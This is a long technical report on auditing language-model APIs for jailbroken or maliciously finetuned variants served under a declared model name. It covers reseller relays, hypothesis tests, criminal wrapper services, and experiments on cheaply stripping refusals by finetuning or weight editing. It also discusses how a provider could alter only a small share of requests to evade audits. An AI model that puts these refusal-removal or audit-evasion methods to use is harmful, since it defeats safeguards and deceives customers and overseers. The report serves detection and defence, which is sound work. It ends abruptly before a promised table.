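# Jailbroken and Maliciously Finetuned Models Served under a Declared Name: The Threat and How to Audit for It

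## What the declared model is, and how a served model can depart from it

Auditing a language-model API means checking whether a company that sells access to a model runs the model it names. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text to the company's computers and get text back. The customer sees a model's name on the price list and in each reply, but the seller writes both, and the customer cannot see the system that produces the text.

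Auditing began with sellers who cut costs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that bills for a large model but secretly runs a smaller or compressed one. In June 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) added jailbroken and maliciously finetuned models to the threat model. These are versions of the declared model in which the seller has disabled the safety behaviour or deliberately changed how the model behaves.

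The provider is whoever answers requests under a model's name, whether the developer, a hosting company or a reseller. The declared model is the model and configuration that the provider says it runs. The served model is whatever produces the returned text, and it includes much more than the model itself.

### From the customer to the host and back

When a tutoring company's program sends a pupil's chemistry question to a model, the request includes the model's name, the question, the company's own instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and some settings. Many customers send their requests to a relay instead of the developer. A relay is an intermediary that forwards requests to another company's model, often more cheaply or in a country where the developer does not sell.

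*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how a relay handles a request. The relay receives the request over an encrypted connection, decrypts it, chooses an upstream service and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. Because the text is unencrypted between the two connections, the relay can add instructions, pick a different model or edit the answer on its way back. The customer cannot inspect what the relay sent upstream and, if the request passed through several relays, cannot tell from a bad answer which one caused it. Some of these changes are routine, such as converting formats, returning stored answers to repeated questions, and switching to a fallback model that the customer has accepted.

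The host's software writes the whole conversation into one long string using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates instructions, user turns and model turns. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token, appends it to the string, and repeats. Decoding settings affect the draw. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn, and other settings exclude the least likely tokens or penalise words already in the text. Many hosts also reduce the precision of the weights, storing each in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, which shifts the probabilities slightly. Filters may block the question before it reaches the model or replace the answer afterwards.

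Honest providers differ on nearly all of this, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, mentions that one model developer's own endpoint applied a penalty of about 1.5 on words already used. Honest copies of a model can differ even with random sampling switched off. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to several API services and to their own copies of two small open models, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to non-deterministic GPU arithmetic and differences in serving software. An auditor therefore cannot detect a departure from the declared model just by checking whether two answers differ.

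### System prompts, refusals and finetuning

A system prompt is text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role, tone or limits. The customer can write one, and the provider can add its own before the customer's without showing it to the customer.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. A jailbreak is input that gets the model to comply anyway, for instance by instructing it to play a character who has no rules. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. This report extends the term to cases where the provider writes the jailbreak and the user may be a schoolchild who asked about chemistry.

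Finetuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. The same glossary has an entry for "fine-tuning circumvention", which is finetuning that removes refusals or other built-in safeguards.

Retraining every weight takes a lot of compute, so people often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 W holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so together they hold about 0.5 million numbers, or 3% as many as W. Zhu and colleagues made their harmful test models this way, at rank 64, from 500 examples on a single GPU. A host can also keep one copy of W in memory and attach the adapter only for some requests.

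### Integrity, as distinct from identity, quality and safety

A served model has integrity when it is the declared model, running in a configuration that the provider has disclosed or that the terms of service allow. Integrity doesn't depend on safety, so a faithful copy of an unsafe model has it, and a provider violates it by secretly making a model more cautious.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower term, "model provenance integrity", for the binding between an advertised model and the backend that answers. The paper studies shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers that do not document where they route requests, and it focuses mainly on identity, meaning which model's weights produced the text. But a provider can keep the right weights and still break its declaration, for example by putting a hidden jailbreak in front of the model, and even a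 perfect identity test would not detect this.

Tools built to identify a model can therefore miss the changes an auditor is looking for. Zhu and colleagues note that designers of model fingerprints want them to survive finetuning, so that a model's origin stays recognisable; an auditor worried about finetuning needs a fingerprint that finetuning changes. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recognises a model by which tool it picks among several equivalent ones, a signal chosen because provider-added system prompts rarely disturb it. This protects honest providers from false accusations, but it would presumably also let many jailbroken models go undetected.

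Output quality is also a poor way to tell whether a served model is the declared one. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the full-precision model scored 78.2% and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%, so a customer who compared scores would take them for the same model.

Zhang and colleagues measured harmfulness on the shadow APIs and found scores below the official model's in some cases and nearly double in others. A researcher who published either score under the official model's name would misreport how harmful that model is. Publishing the low score would be the more dangerous mistake, since it could make an unsafe model look fit for use.

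*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which deals with auditing services that write code, uses a list to define which configurations count as declared. The provider's claim consists of a model plus the deployments it may use, such as reasoning switched on or off, certain system prompts, or an official low-precision version. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, the paper lists nine such deployments, drawn from the developer's documentation and common practice. Three derivatives of the model, including a copy with its refusals removed, behaved more like the default deployment (median distances of 1.7 to 3.1 on a standardised scale) than services in three of the permitted deployments did (4.6 to 13.5). The size of a change in behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the provider served what it declared. The auditor needs a list that doesn't come from the behavioural data, and has to guess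 at it if the provider publishes no system prompts.

### Jailbroken and maliciously finetuned variants

An altered variant is the declared model after a change to its behavior that the provider has not disclosed. It comes in two main forms.

In a jailbroken variant, hidden instructions switch off the safety behaviour and the weights are unchanged. The provider needs no access to the weights, so a relay can jailbreak a proprietary model that it resells, and can do so on only some requests. The hidden text adds input tokens to every request that includes it. Wu and colleagues found that five of 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, though they could not tell whether extra text or altered accounting caused the difference. The added computation also puts such a variant outside some threat models. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing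 framework, assumes that the provider wants to save or make money and excludes attacks that increase computation.

A maliciously finetuned variant is a model that the provider has trained further to remove safeguards or add harmful behaviour. To do this, the provider needs either the weights or access to a finetuning service offered by the developer. Finetuning can also produce behaviour that a prompt produces less reliably. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists both jailbroken and maliciously finetuned models among the risks of buying from a relay. Under finetuning it includes backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. A provider can also combine jailbreaking with finetuning.

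The prompt or the finetuning breaches integrity only when the served model differs from the declared one. A company may advertise a model with its refusals removed, and customers may buy it for that reason. The unrestricted model is then the declared one, so serving it satisfies the definition of integrity, but serving the same weights under the ordinary model's name violates it. The provider's motive doesn't matter, so an accidental substitution is also a breach. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, whose server ignored the requested model name when only one model was running. A customer who asked such a server for a different model would get the wrong one.

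### A hypothesis test on twenty questions

Genuine copies of the declared model word their answers differently, so auditors compare response frequencies and need a rule for how large a difference is too large. Suppose an auditor has a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the declared model, and has found borderline questions that the reference model refuses nine times in ten. The auditor sends 20 of these questions to the provider and counts how many the served model answers.

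The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that the provider is honest. If it is true, the model answers each question with probability 0.1, so we expect it to answer about two of the 20. Suppose it answers six. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here, that is the probability of six or more answers, which is 1.1%.

The auditor should fix the rule before seeing the results. With the rule "flag the provider at five or more answers", the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of flagging an honest provider, is 4.3%. Power is the probability of flagging a provider that serves something other than the declared model. It depends heavily on the altered share q, the fraction of requests that the altered variant handles. If a jailbroken variant answers every question and handles a quarter of the traffic, the overall answer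 rate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.325, and the power is 83%. If it handles a tenth of the traffic, the answer rate is 0.19 and the power is only 33%.

An honest provider might also serve the model with a documented system prompt that makes it a little more forthcoming, so that it answers with probability 0.2.

| Rule | Honest, default prompt | Honest, forthcoming prompt | Jailbroken, q = 0.10 | Jailbroken, q = 0.25 |
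|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 5 or more answers | 4.3% | 37% | 33% | 83% |
| Flag at 8 or more answers | 0.04% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 31% |

Under the first rule, the honest provider with the forthcoming prompt gets flagged more often than the one that jailbreaks a tenth of its traffic. The auditor can protect the honest provider by widening the null hypothesis to cover both honest configurations and raising the threshold to eight. *API-TAIL* and others call this a composite null, under which a provider is honest if it matches any one of a set of legitimate configurations. The change reduces the test's power, as the table's second row shows. Even a count of zero would not expose a model that the provider had secretly made stricter, because an honest provider returns no answers 12% of the time.

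### What the auditor can see

The auditor may be a customer, a researcher or an official, and most auditors see only the text a model returns. Miao and colleagues point out that an auditor can detect a discrepancy from text alone without learning its cause, because a different model, an added tool or a rewritten prompt may each change the answers.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to tokens. These can reveal much smaller changes in the model than a handful of sampled answers can, but the provider decides whether to release them. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues tabulated in March 2025, four returned no log-probabilities, two returned only a single token's value at each step, and the most that any provider returned was the top 20.

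An inspector with access to the provider's machines could compare the weights directly, but outsiders don't have that access. The nearest substitute is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code and data a machine has loaded. It requires the provider to take part, and the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

An audit also depends on what the auditor can compare the served model with. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, and can then calculate how probable any returned text is under the declared model. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test requires this calculation. The weights of a proprietary model stay with its developer, so the reference has to be the developer's own API. That reference is useful for auditing a reseller, but if the suspect is the developer, the same company controls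 both the reference and the served model, and an outsider has little to compare them with except the company's past answers.

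## Why a provider would serve a jailbroken or maliciously finetuned model

A provider that swaps in a cheaper model saves money on every request, whereas jailbreaking or finetuning the declared model costs extra. A provider that serves a jailbroken or maliciously finetuned model must therefore have a motive other than saving money, or not know that it is serving one.

There are five plausible explanations. Customers may want fewer refusals. A reseller may be passing off another company's model as its own. The provider may want to influence what people read, buy or build. An insider or intruder may have changed the system. Finally, someone may have made a mistake. An auditor needs to tell these apart because they predict differences in what share of requests is affected and which ones. The evidence comes mostly from security companies' case reports and journalism about the reseller trade,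 and it covers some explanations much better than others.

### Who stands between the developer and the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow customers in China to use their models, but resellers sell them access. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes sellers who advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward each request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building are in this business, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

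Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which few participants handle more than one or two stages. Merchants register accounts in bulk. A relay spreads requests across those accounts and replaces accounts that the model developer closes. The relay's customers include individual developers, companies that use it for internal work, and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it. Some customers build the relay into their products, whose users then depend on a company they have never heard of.

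The relay trade is easy to join. One person can set up a relay with open-source software, according to Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese account of the trade's profits, and agents who bring in buyers earn commissions of 20% to 40%. Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) ranks 49 relays by price, with the cheapest selling at 97.8% below the official rate. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports that some of the supply comes from hijacked accounts and free trial credits. Start-up founders also receive offers. Lenhard's *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026) reproduces a message offering relays to OpenAI and Claude at 40% to 50% off, and a chat with a broker who supplies an API endpoint instead of keys.

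A seller can alter requests or responses only if the buyer gets an endpoint instead of a key. Chinese sellers use separate words for the two, according to 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026), a late-November report on the trade. A buyer of an "official key" (官K) connects directly to the developer, so the seller never handles the text, though he may have sold the same key to several people. A buyer of an "official relay" (官转) sends everything through the seller's system.

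The same report profiles Chen Kai, a former loan broker who now finds customers for a relay. Chen says many sellers raise their margins by diluting the product, mixing in other models and falsifying the rate at which they deduct credit. The sellers' jargon includes "zero injection" (0注入), which presumably means that the relay adds no text of its own to a request. Sellers probably promise this because buyers have begun to worry about it.

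This reporting gives much stronger evidence of opportunity than of motive. Qian lists three ways for a relay to make money: reselling cheaply acquired access, swapping models and inflating token counts, and keeping customers' logs, which some Chinese developers believe operators sell as training data. None of these requires changing a model's safety behaviour.

### Customers who want fewer refusals

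Demand for models that don't refuse is clearly large. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found more than 11,000 such models by starting from a small set of known examples and mapping how models and training datasets were connected. It reports over 19 million installs for one of them. Download counts overstate the number of users, since automated systems can fetch the same files many times.

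Some companies meet this demand openly. One advertises models with their refusals removed on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, to security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors. It says its newest large model is based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Customers can set their own rules for which requests the service refuses, rewrites or redacts. The company does not deceive anyone, because it serves the models it declares.

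Providers have less reason to serve an unrestricted model secretly when customers can buy one openly. A host might still secretly loosen the ordinary model's restrictions to stop complaints about refusals, or to keep customers whose employers have approved only the ordinary model. A reseller could also buy from an unrestricted host and sell the output to unsuspecting customers under the original model's name. The advertised service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so switching to it would take one line of code. The evidence of demand doesn't show that anyone has done any of this.

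A host with this motive can use a model with weakened refusals for every request, which makes the altered share q equal to 1. Most customers wouldn't notice, because their questions never come near a refusal. Or the host can use the ordinary model by default and switch to the altered one only when the ordinary model refuses. If the ordinary model refuses one request in a hundred, q is 0.01 over all traffic, but it is 0.9 on borderline questions that the model refuses nine times in ten. An auditor would therefore catch either host quickly by asking such borderline questions, but could miss both by sampling everyday traffic.

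### Someone else's model sold as one's own

A seller can offer an unrestricted model without training one. *Malla* (2024), a study of language-model services on underground marketplaces, describes vendors who misuse public APIs or run uncensored models, then sell access through a website or a third-party platform. According to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a newsletter's summary of academic research, one such service took in more than $28,000 in two months, and services that used models finetuned for malicious output charged more than the others.

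Wrappers around well-known models have appeared regularly since. *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (The Record, 2025) describes a tool that an account posted on the criminal forum BreachForums in February 2025. Researchers at Cato Networks judged it to be xAI's Grok behind a system prompt written to defeat the model's safeguards. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool for probing computer systems on jailbroken Claude models.

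Kriminal is the case with the most published detail. Its operators sell it as their own uncensored model, from $12.99 a month, and told readers of a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, published evidence to the contrary on 19 August 2026 (date from SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak*, 2026).

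According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, researchers read the JavaScript that Kriminal's site sends to every visitor's browser and found the suppliers listed by name, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit. Grok was the main model for all chats. Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 came through OpenRouter, a legitimate aggregator. Claude handled long documents, but the code did not show how Kriminal obtained it. The researchers also got the service to print its hidden instructions, a single block of text that the operators add to every request.

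When the researchers asked the service which model it used, it answered Grok 4, but the code mentions only versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats such answers as suggestive and bases its conclusion on the code. That seems right, because the answer identified the correct company but apparently the wrong model.

Kriminal deceived its customers about where the model came from, although they did get the unrestricted answers they had paid for. It also deceived the upstream developer, xAI, which did not know it was supplying a service built to defeat xAI's own safeguards. ThreatDown points out that each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. Closing one account may not help much, because Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes brokers on underground markets offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

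A wrapper of this kind alters every request, so q is 1. An auditor would have no reference model called Kriminal to compare it with, and would have to work out which known model was answering. The case matters to buyers of ordinary models because a relay that sells Grok as Grok could add the same block of text, and its customers would have no reason to expect it.

Luciferus, another subscription service, appears to alter the model's weights instead. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Sophos found it advertised on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. The seller claims that the model is proprietary and has 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and assessed, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The researchers asked the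 cheapest tier for a simple remote-access trojan and received source code, which they did not run.

If Sophos is right about Qwen, the seller deceived customers about the model's origin without involving its developer, Alibaba, which receives no requests from copies that other people host. Serving such a copy also works for longer than relying on a jailbreak. A developer can patch its model or filters against a jailbreak and disable every service that depends on it, but it can't patch a copy that the seller controls. A seller who wants a stable product therefore has a reason to prefer altered weights, which would again affect every request.

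### Steering, advertising and planted flaws

A provider may be more interested in changing what the model recommends than what it refuses. It could make the model favour a political position, promote products for a fee, or write code with a weakness that the provider can exploit later. This motive is inferred mostly from what a provider could do, rather than from known cases. Qian reports that Chinese developers warn of promotion, fraud and blackmail by relays, but those warnings are about relays leaking or selling data, not altering answers.

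The logs would still be useful to a relay operator who wanted to alter answers. Requests from a coding assistant include parts of the customer's software and show which problems the customer is working on, so the operator could learn from them whose code was worth weakening.

Which responses a provider would alter depends on its aim. A provider that sells product placements would alter its responses to as many relevant requests as it could, such as every request for advice on buying headphones, because the advertiser gains from each reader. It would leave other responses alone. A provider with a political aim would likewise target requests on particular topics. A planted software flaw is most valuable in the code of a few particular companies, so a careful attacker would alter only the responses sent to them. The share of altered responses could then be high for one customer and zero for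 everyone else, including an auditor who tests from a separate account.

In all of these cases the provider deceives the customer, and if it resells another company's model, it also damages that developer's reputation. Testing refusals would not help, because the provider does not need to change how the model refuses.

### Changes the company doesn't know about

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's account there was answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the account's prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten review and monitor the account's answers around the clock.

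According to xAI, whoever made the change deceived both users and the company. Outsiders could see that the answers had changed, but they could not verify xAI's claim that the change was unauthorised.

An edit to a shared prompt affects every request that uses that prompt and no others. According to xAI, this edit affected the Grok account on X, so API customers who supplied their own instructions would presumably have seen nothing unusual. Such a change starts suddenly and may last only hours if users complain. An auditor who tests once a month has about a one-in-thirty chance of testing during a one-day change. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed would instead alter few requests over a long time, more like the careful attacker who targets a customer's code.

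The intruder can also be a relay in the reseller chain. If the relay adds instructions to the model, a smaller reseller that buys wholesale from it sells the altered variant in good faith, and the relay has deceived both the reseller and its customers.

### Mistakes

A provider can serve an unsafe model by mistake. A host that attaches different adapters for different customers can attach the wrong one. Experiments show that finetuning can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect, so a company may cause this when it finetunes a model to improve its customer service. The LM Studio bug, where the server ignored the requested model name, is a milder mistake of this kind.

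When an alteration is accidental, whether it affects a request depends on which machine handles the request, not on what the request is about. If one server in a pool of 20 loads the wrong adapter and the pool shares traffic evenly, 5% of requests reach the altered model (q = 0.05), spread at random over customers and topics. A finetune with an unwanted side effect affects every request, though perhaps only slightly. In both cases customers don't get what they were promised, but nobody is trying to deceive them or to recognise auditors and give them clean answers.

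The test uses 20 borderline questions and flags a provider that answers five or more. Its results differ greatly across these patterns.

| What the provider serves | Chance that the test flags it |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted variant, used only when the ordinary model refuses | 100% |
| Hidden jailbreak on every request | 100% |
| Slanted answers about one kind of product, refusals intact | 4.3% |
| Refusals removed by an intruder for one day, with one test every 30 days | 7.5% |
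| Wrong adapter, without refusals, on one server in 20 | 15% |

The 4.3% is the test's false-alarm rate, so against slanted product advice the test is worthless.

### Whether anyone has covertly served a maliciously finetuned model

None of these cases shows a provider covertly serving a maliciously finetuned model under the ordinary model's name. Kriminal used a hidden prompt and its own brand. Luciferus may well run on altered weights, but its seller advertises the lack of restrictions. The provider that hosts unrestricted models discloses what it sells, and the change to Grok was to a prompt.

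The absence of known cases is weak or strong evidence depending on how likely such a provider would be to get caught. Suppose ten providers were doing it and each ran an independent 5% risk of public exposure. The chance that none would be exposed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so it would be unsurprising to have no known cases. If each ran a 50% risk, that chance would be about 0.1%, and having no known cases would be strong evidence that fewer than ten providers were doing it.

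A host that removes a popular model's refusals on every request probably runs a high risk of exposure, because customers would notice the difference and post about it. The absence of a known case is therefore some evidence against crude and widespread tampering, but very little evidence about a trigger that only certain inputs set off or a variant served to a single customer. Published audits of resellers mostly test for cheaper substitutes, and when an audit finds unusually harmful answers, as Zhang and colleagues' did, the cause could be another model, a hidden prompt or a finetune.

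The lack of reports also doesn't suggest that the practice is common but well hidden. The reporting on resellers is much better evidence of ordinary cheating over price.

### What a reputable host would gain

An established host arguably has almost nothing to gain from serving a jailbroken or maliciously finetuned model. Its revenue depends on customers trusting that they get the model they pay for. Secretly serving an unrestricted model would expose it to lawsuits and the loss of large accounts, and would bring in little, since customers who want such a model can buy one openly elsewhere. Hidden advertising in the model's answers is more tempting, but a company with a reputation to protect could sell disclosed ads at much lower risk. Even an unscrupulous relay would usually earn more by substituting a cheaper model than by changing how the declared one behaves.

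This argument seems right about deliberate policy at well-known hosts, but it doesn't cover insiders, intruders or mistakes, because none of these requires the company to gain anything. xAI was a large developer with a review process for prompt changes, and by its own account somebody bypassed it. A good reputation makes a company less likely to deliberately deceive its customers, but does much less to ensure that the company knows what its servers are running.

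The objection also does not apply to customers who never chose a reputable host, such as the small businesses that buy from Chen Kai's relay or the users of a product whose maker routes its requests through a relay.

If a host serves such a model because of an insider or a mistake, the host, like its users, doesn't know and has its own reasons to want an audit. It can compare the weights and prompts on its servers with the approved versions.

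## How altered variants behave: experiments on modified models

An outside auditor can't compare weights as a host can, so detection depends on where an alteration shows in the answers. An alteration might change every answer slightly, change only the refusals, or do nothing until a particular word appears in a request. Researchers have built variants that behave in each of these ways and compared them with the originals. Most of these researchers were studying safety training rather than auditing, so some of the measurements auditors would most want are missing.

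### KL divergence

Several of these experiments report how far an altered model has drifted from the original as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives token i the probability P(i), and the altered model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. Suppose the original opens its answers to some harmless question with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Here" 40% of the time, and the altered model does so 70% and 30% of the time. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.02 nats. On a borderline question that the original refuses nine times in ten and the altered model refuses one time in ten, it is 1.76 nats.

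The divergence is roughly how much evidence one answer gives about which model produced it. An auditor who knew both distributions exactly would need about 140 answers to the harmless question to reach odds of 20 to 1, but only two to the borderline one. Real auditors need more, because they know at most the original model's distribution and honest hosts differ a little from one another.

### Hidden instructions

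Given the customer's instructions s and a question x, the declared model samples its answer y from a distribution p(y | s, x). If the provider inserts hidden text h, the same weights sample from p(y | h, s, x) instead. The model conditions every token of every answer on the hidden text, so the text can change tone, length and wording even when the question has nothing to do with safety. The size of the change depends on the text, and most published figures are about harmful requests.

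The system prompt alone can change how often a model gives harmful answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 330 harmful instructions under each of four system prompts and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The weights were identical throughout, but the share of answers with the worst rating ranged from 0% to 5.5%. It was 0% under a role-play prompt designed to make the model obey any instruction, possibly because OpenAI had trained the model to resist such prompts. It was highest under the standard prompt of a public dataset of everyday tasks.

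*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports how several jailbreaks performed on a benchmark of 159 harmful requests. Human-written jailbreak texts that were not adapted to each request raised the share of requests that Qwen 72B fulfilled from 8.5% to 42.2%, but the share stayed at zero for Llama-2 70B. These models are old, and Kriminal's operators evidently found a text that works on Grok, but a provider still can't assume that a hidden jailbreak will work. Even when one does, the jailbroken variant may refuse some requests, and an auditor has to allow for that.

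Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment on models that had learned to refuse harmless topics. Jailbreaks got these models to answer again but cut the accuracy of their answers by up to 92%. A jailbroken variant might therefore score noticeably lower on a benchmark than the declared model, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Finetuning on harmful and harmless data

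Removing refusals by finetuning takes very little data. In 2023 Qi and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's finetuning service, for less than $0.20. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to 80%.

Finetuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were answered more often than others, which can guide the choice of test questions.

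Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the harmless version on eight open chat models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They made 138 finetuned copies, 120 of them with low-rank adapters trained on 1,600 examples, and counted how many of 288 harmful requests each copy answered. In 84 copies the share rose by at least ten percentage points. Four of the models show the range:

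| Model | Harmful requests answered before finetuning | Adapter copies with weakened refusals | Harmful requests those copies answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

Finetuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in every model. Finetuning on maths problems or medical exam questions left refusals nearly intact, except that maths problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Runs that were identical except for their random seed differed by up to 26 points. Retraining all the weights weakened refusals more than training an adapter did.

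A company therefore can't tell from its training data whether a model will still refuse harmful requests after training, and has to test the trained model. An accidental variant would be harder to catch than a deliberate one, because a copy of Qwen3-32B that answers 15% of harmful requests still refuses most of those an auditor sends.

Benchmark scores would probably not reveal that someone had finetuned a model to stop refusing. Arditi and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which such finetuning did little damage to general ability, though one of them found lower accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods.

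### Shallow safety training

Refusals are easy to remove partly because safety training changes little beyond the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to their harmful instructions. When the researchers made the base model, which has had no safety training, start its answers with phrases like these, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training only had to make the model start a refusal, because the base model could already continue one.

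They also ran the safety-trained model and the base model over the same harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the two at each token position. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the chance that the safety-trained models would continue harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

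One reason is that people don't write training examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, from June 2026, gives a more general reason. Once an answer has begun one way, the model already assigns high probability to continuing that way, so training has little to correct at later positions. The paper shows mathematically that most of the learning therefore happens at the tokens that start the refusal.

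When Qi, Panda and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The finetuned model's predictions differed most from the original's in the first few tokens of an answer, which is also where safety training had changed the model most.

For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activations. Applied unchanged to the finetuned copies, the probe worked as well at the last token of the request as it had on the original models. This held in all 138 copies, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, copies with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation. The models still carried the information that a request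 was harmful, but it had less effect on how they began their answers.

An outsider can't run a probe, but the result suggests that the opening of an answer to a borderline question carries most of the information about refusals. An auditor who cuts answers off after ten tokens can ask many more questions for the same price.

The opening of an answer is an imperfect guide to whether the model complied. Young compared a count of refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens with the verdicts of a judge model that read the whole answer. For models with their refusals removed, the two methods agreed on average, but for a typical model they differed by seven percentage points in one direction or the other. This matters less to an auditor than to a safety researcher, because the auditor only needs to see whether the served model's openings differ from the reference model's.

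The advice about openings suits models that answer without reasoning first, and Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off in their Qwen3 dense models. Many newer models reason before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains such models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety questions but low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses a request and then decides what to do. The effect of the training builds during the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. An auditor of such a model would want to see the assessment, but can't if the provider hides the reasoning.

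### Removing refusals by editing the weights

Some people who publish models with refusals removed edit the weights directly instead of finetuning. The method grew out of work by Arditi and colleagues, who averaged a model's activations (the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer) over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. In all 13 chat models tested, erasing this direction sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model to erase the direction permanently cost less than $5 in computing.

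*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions differ. Those for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusing unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering a model along any of the directions has much the same effect. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core, with extra components for each kind of refusal.

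For an auditor, the main question is how much such an edit disturbs answers to harmless prompts. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, applied one editing tool to eight models and measured the KL divergence of the first token on 100 harmless prompts. These are six of them:

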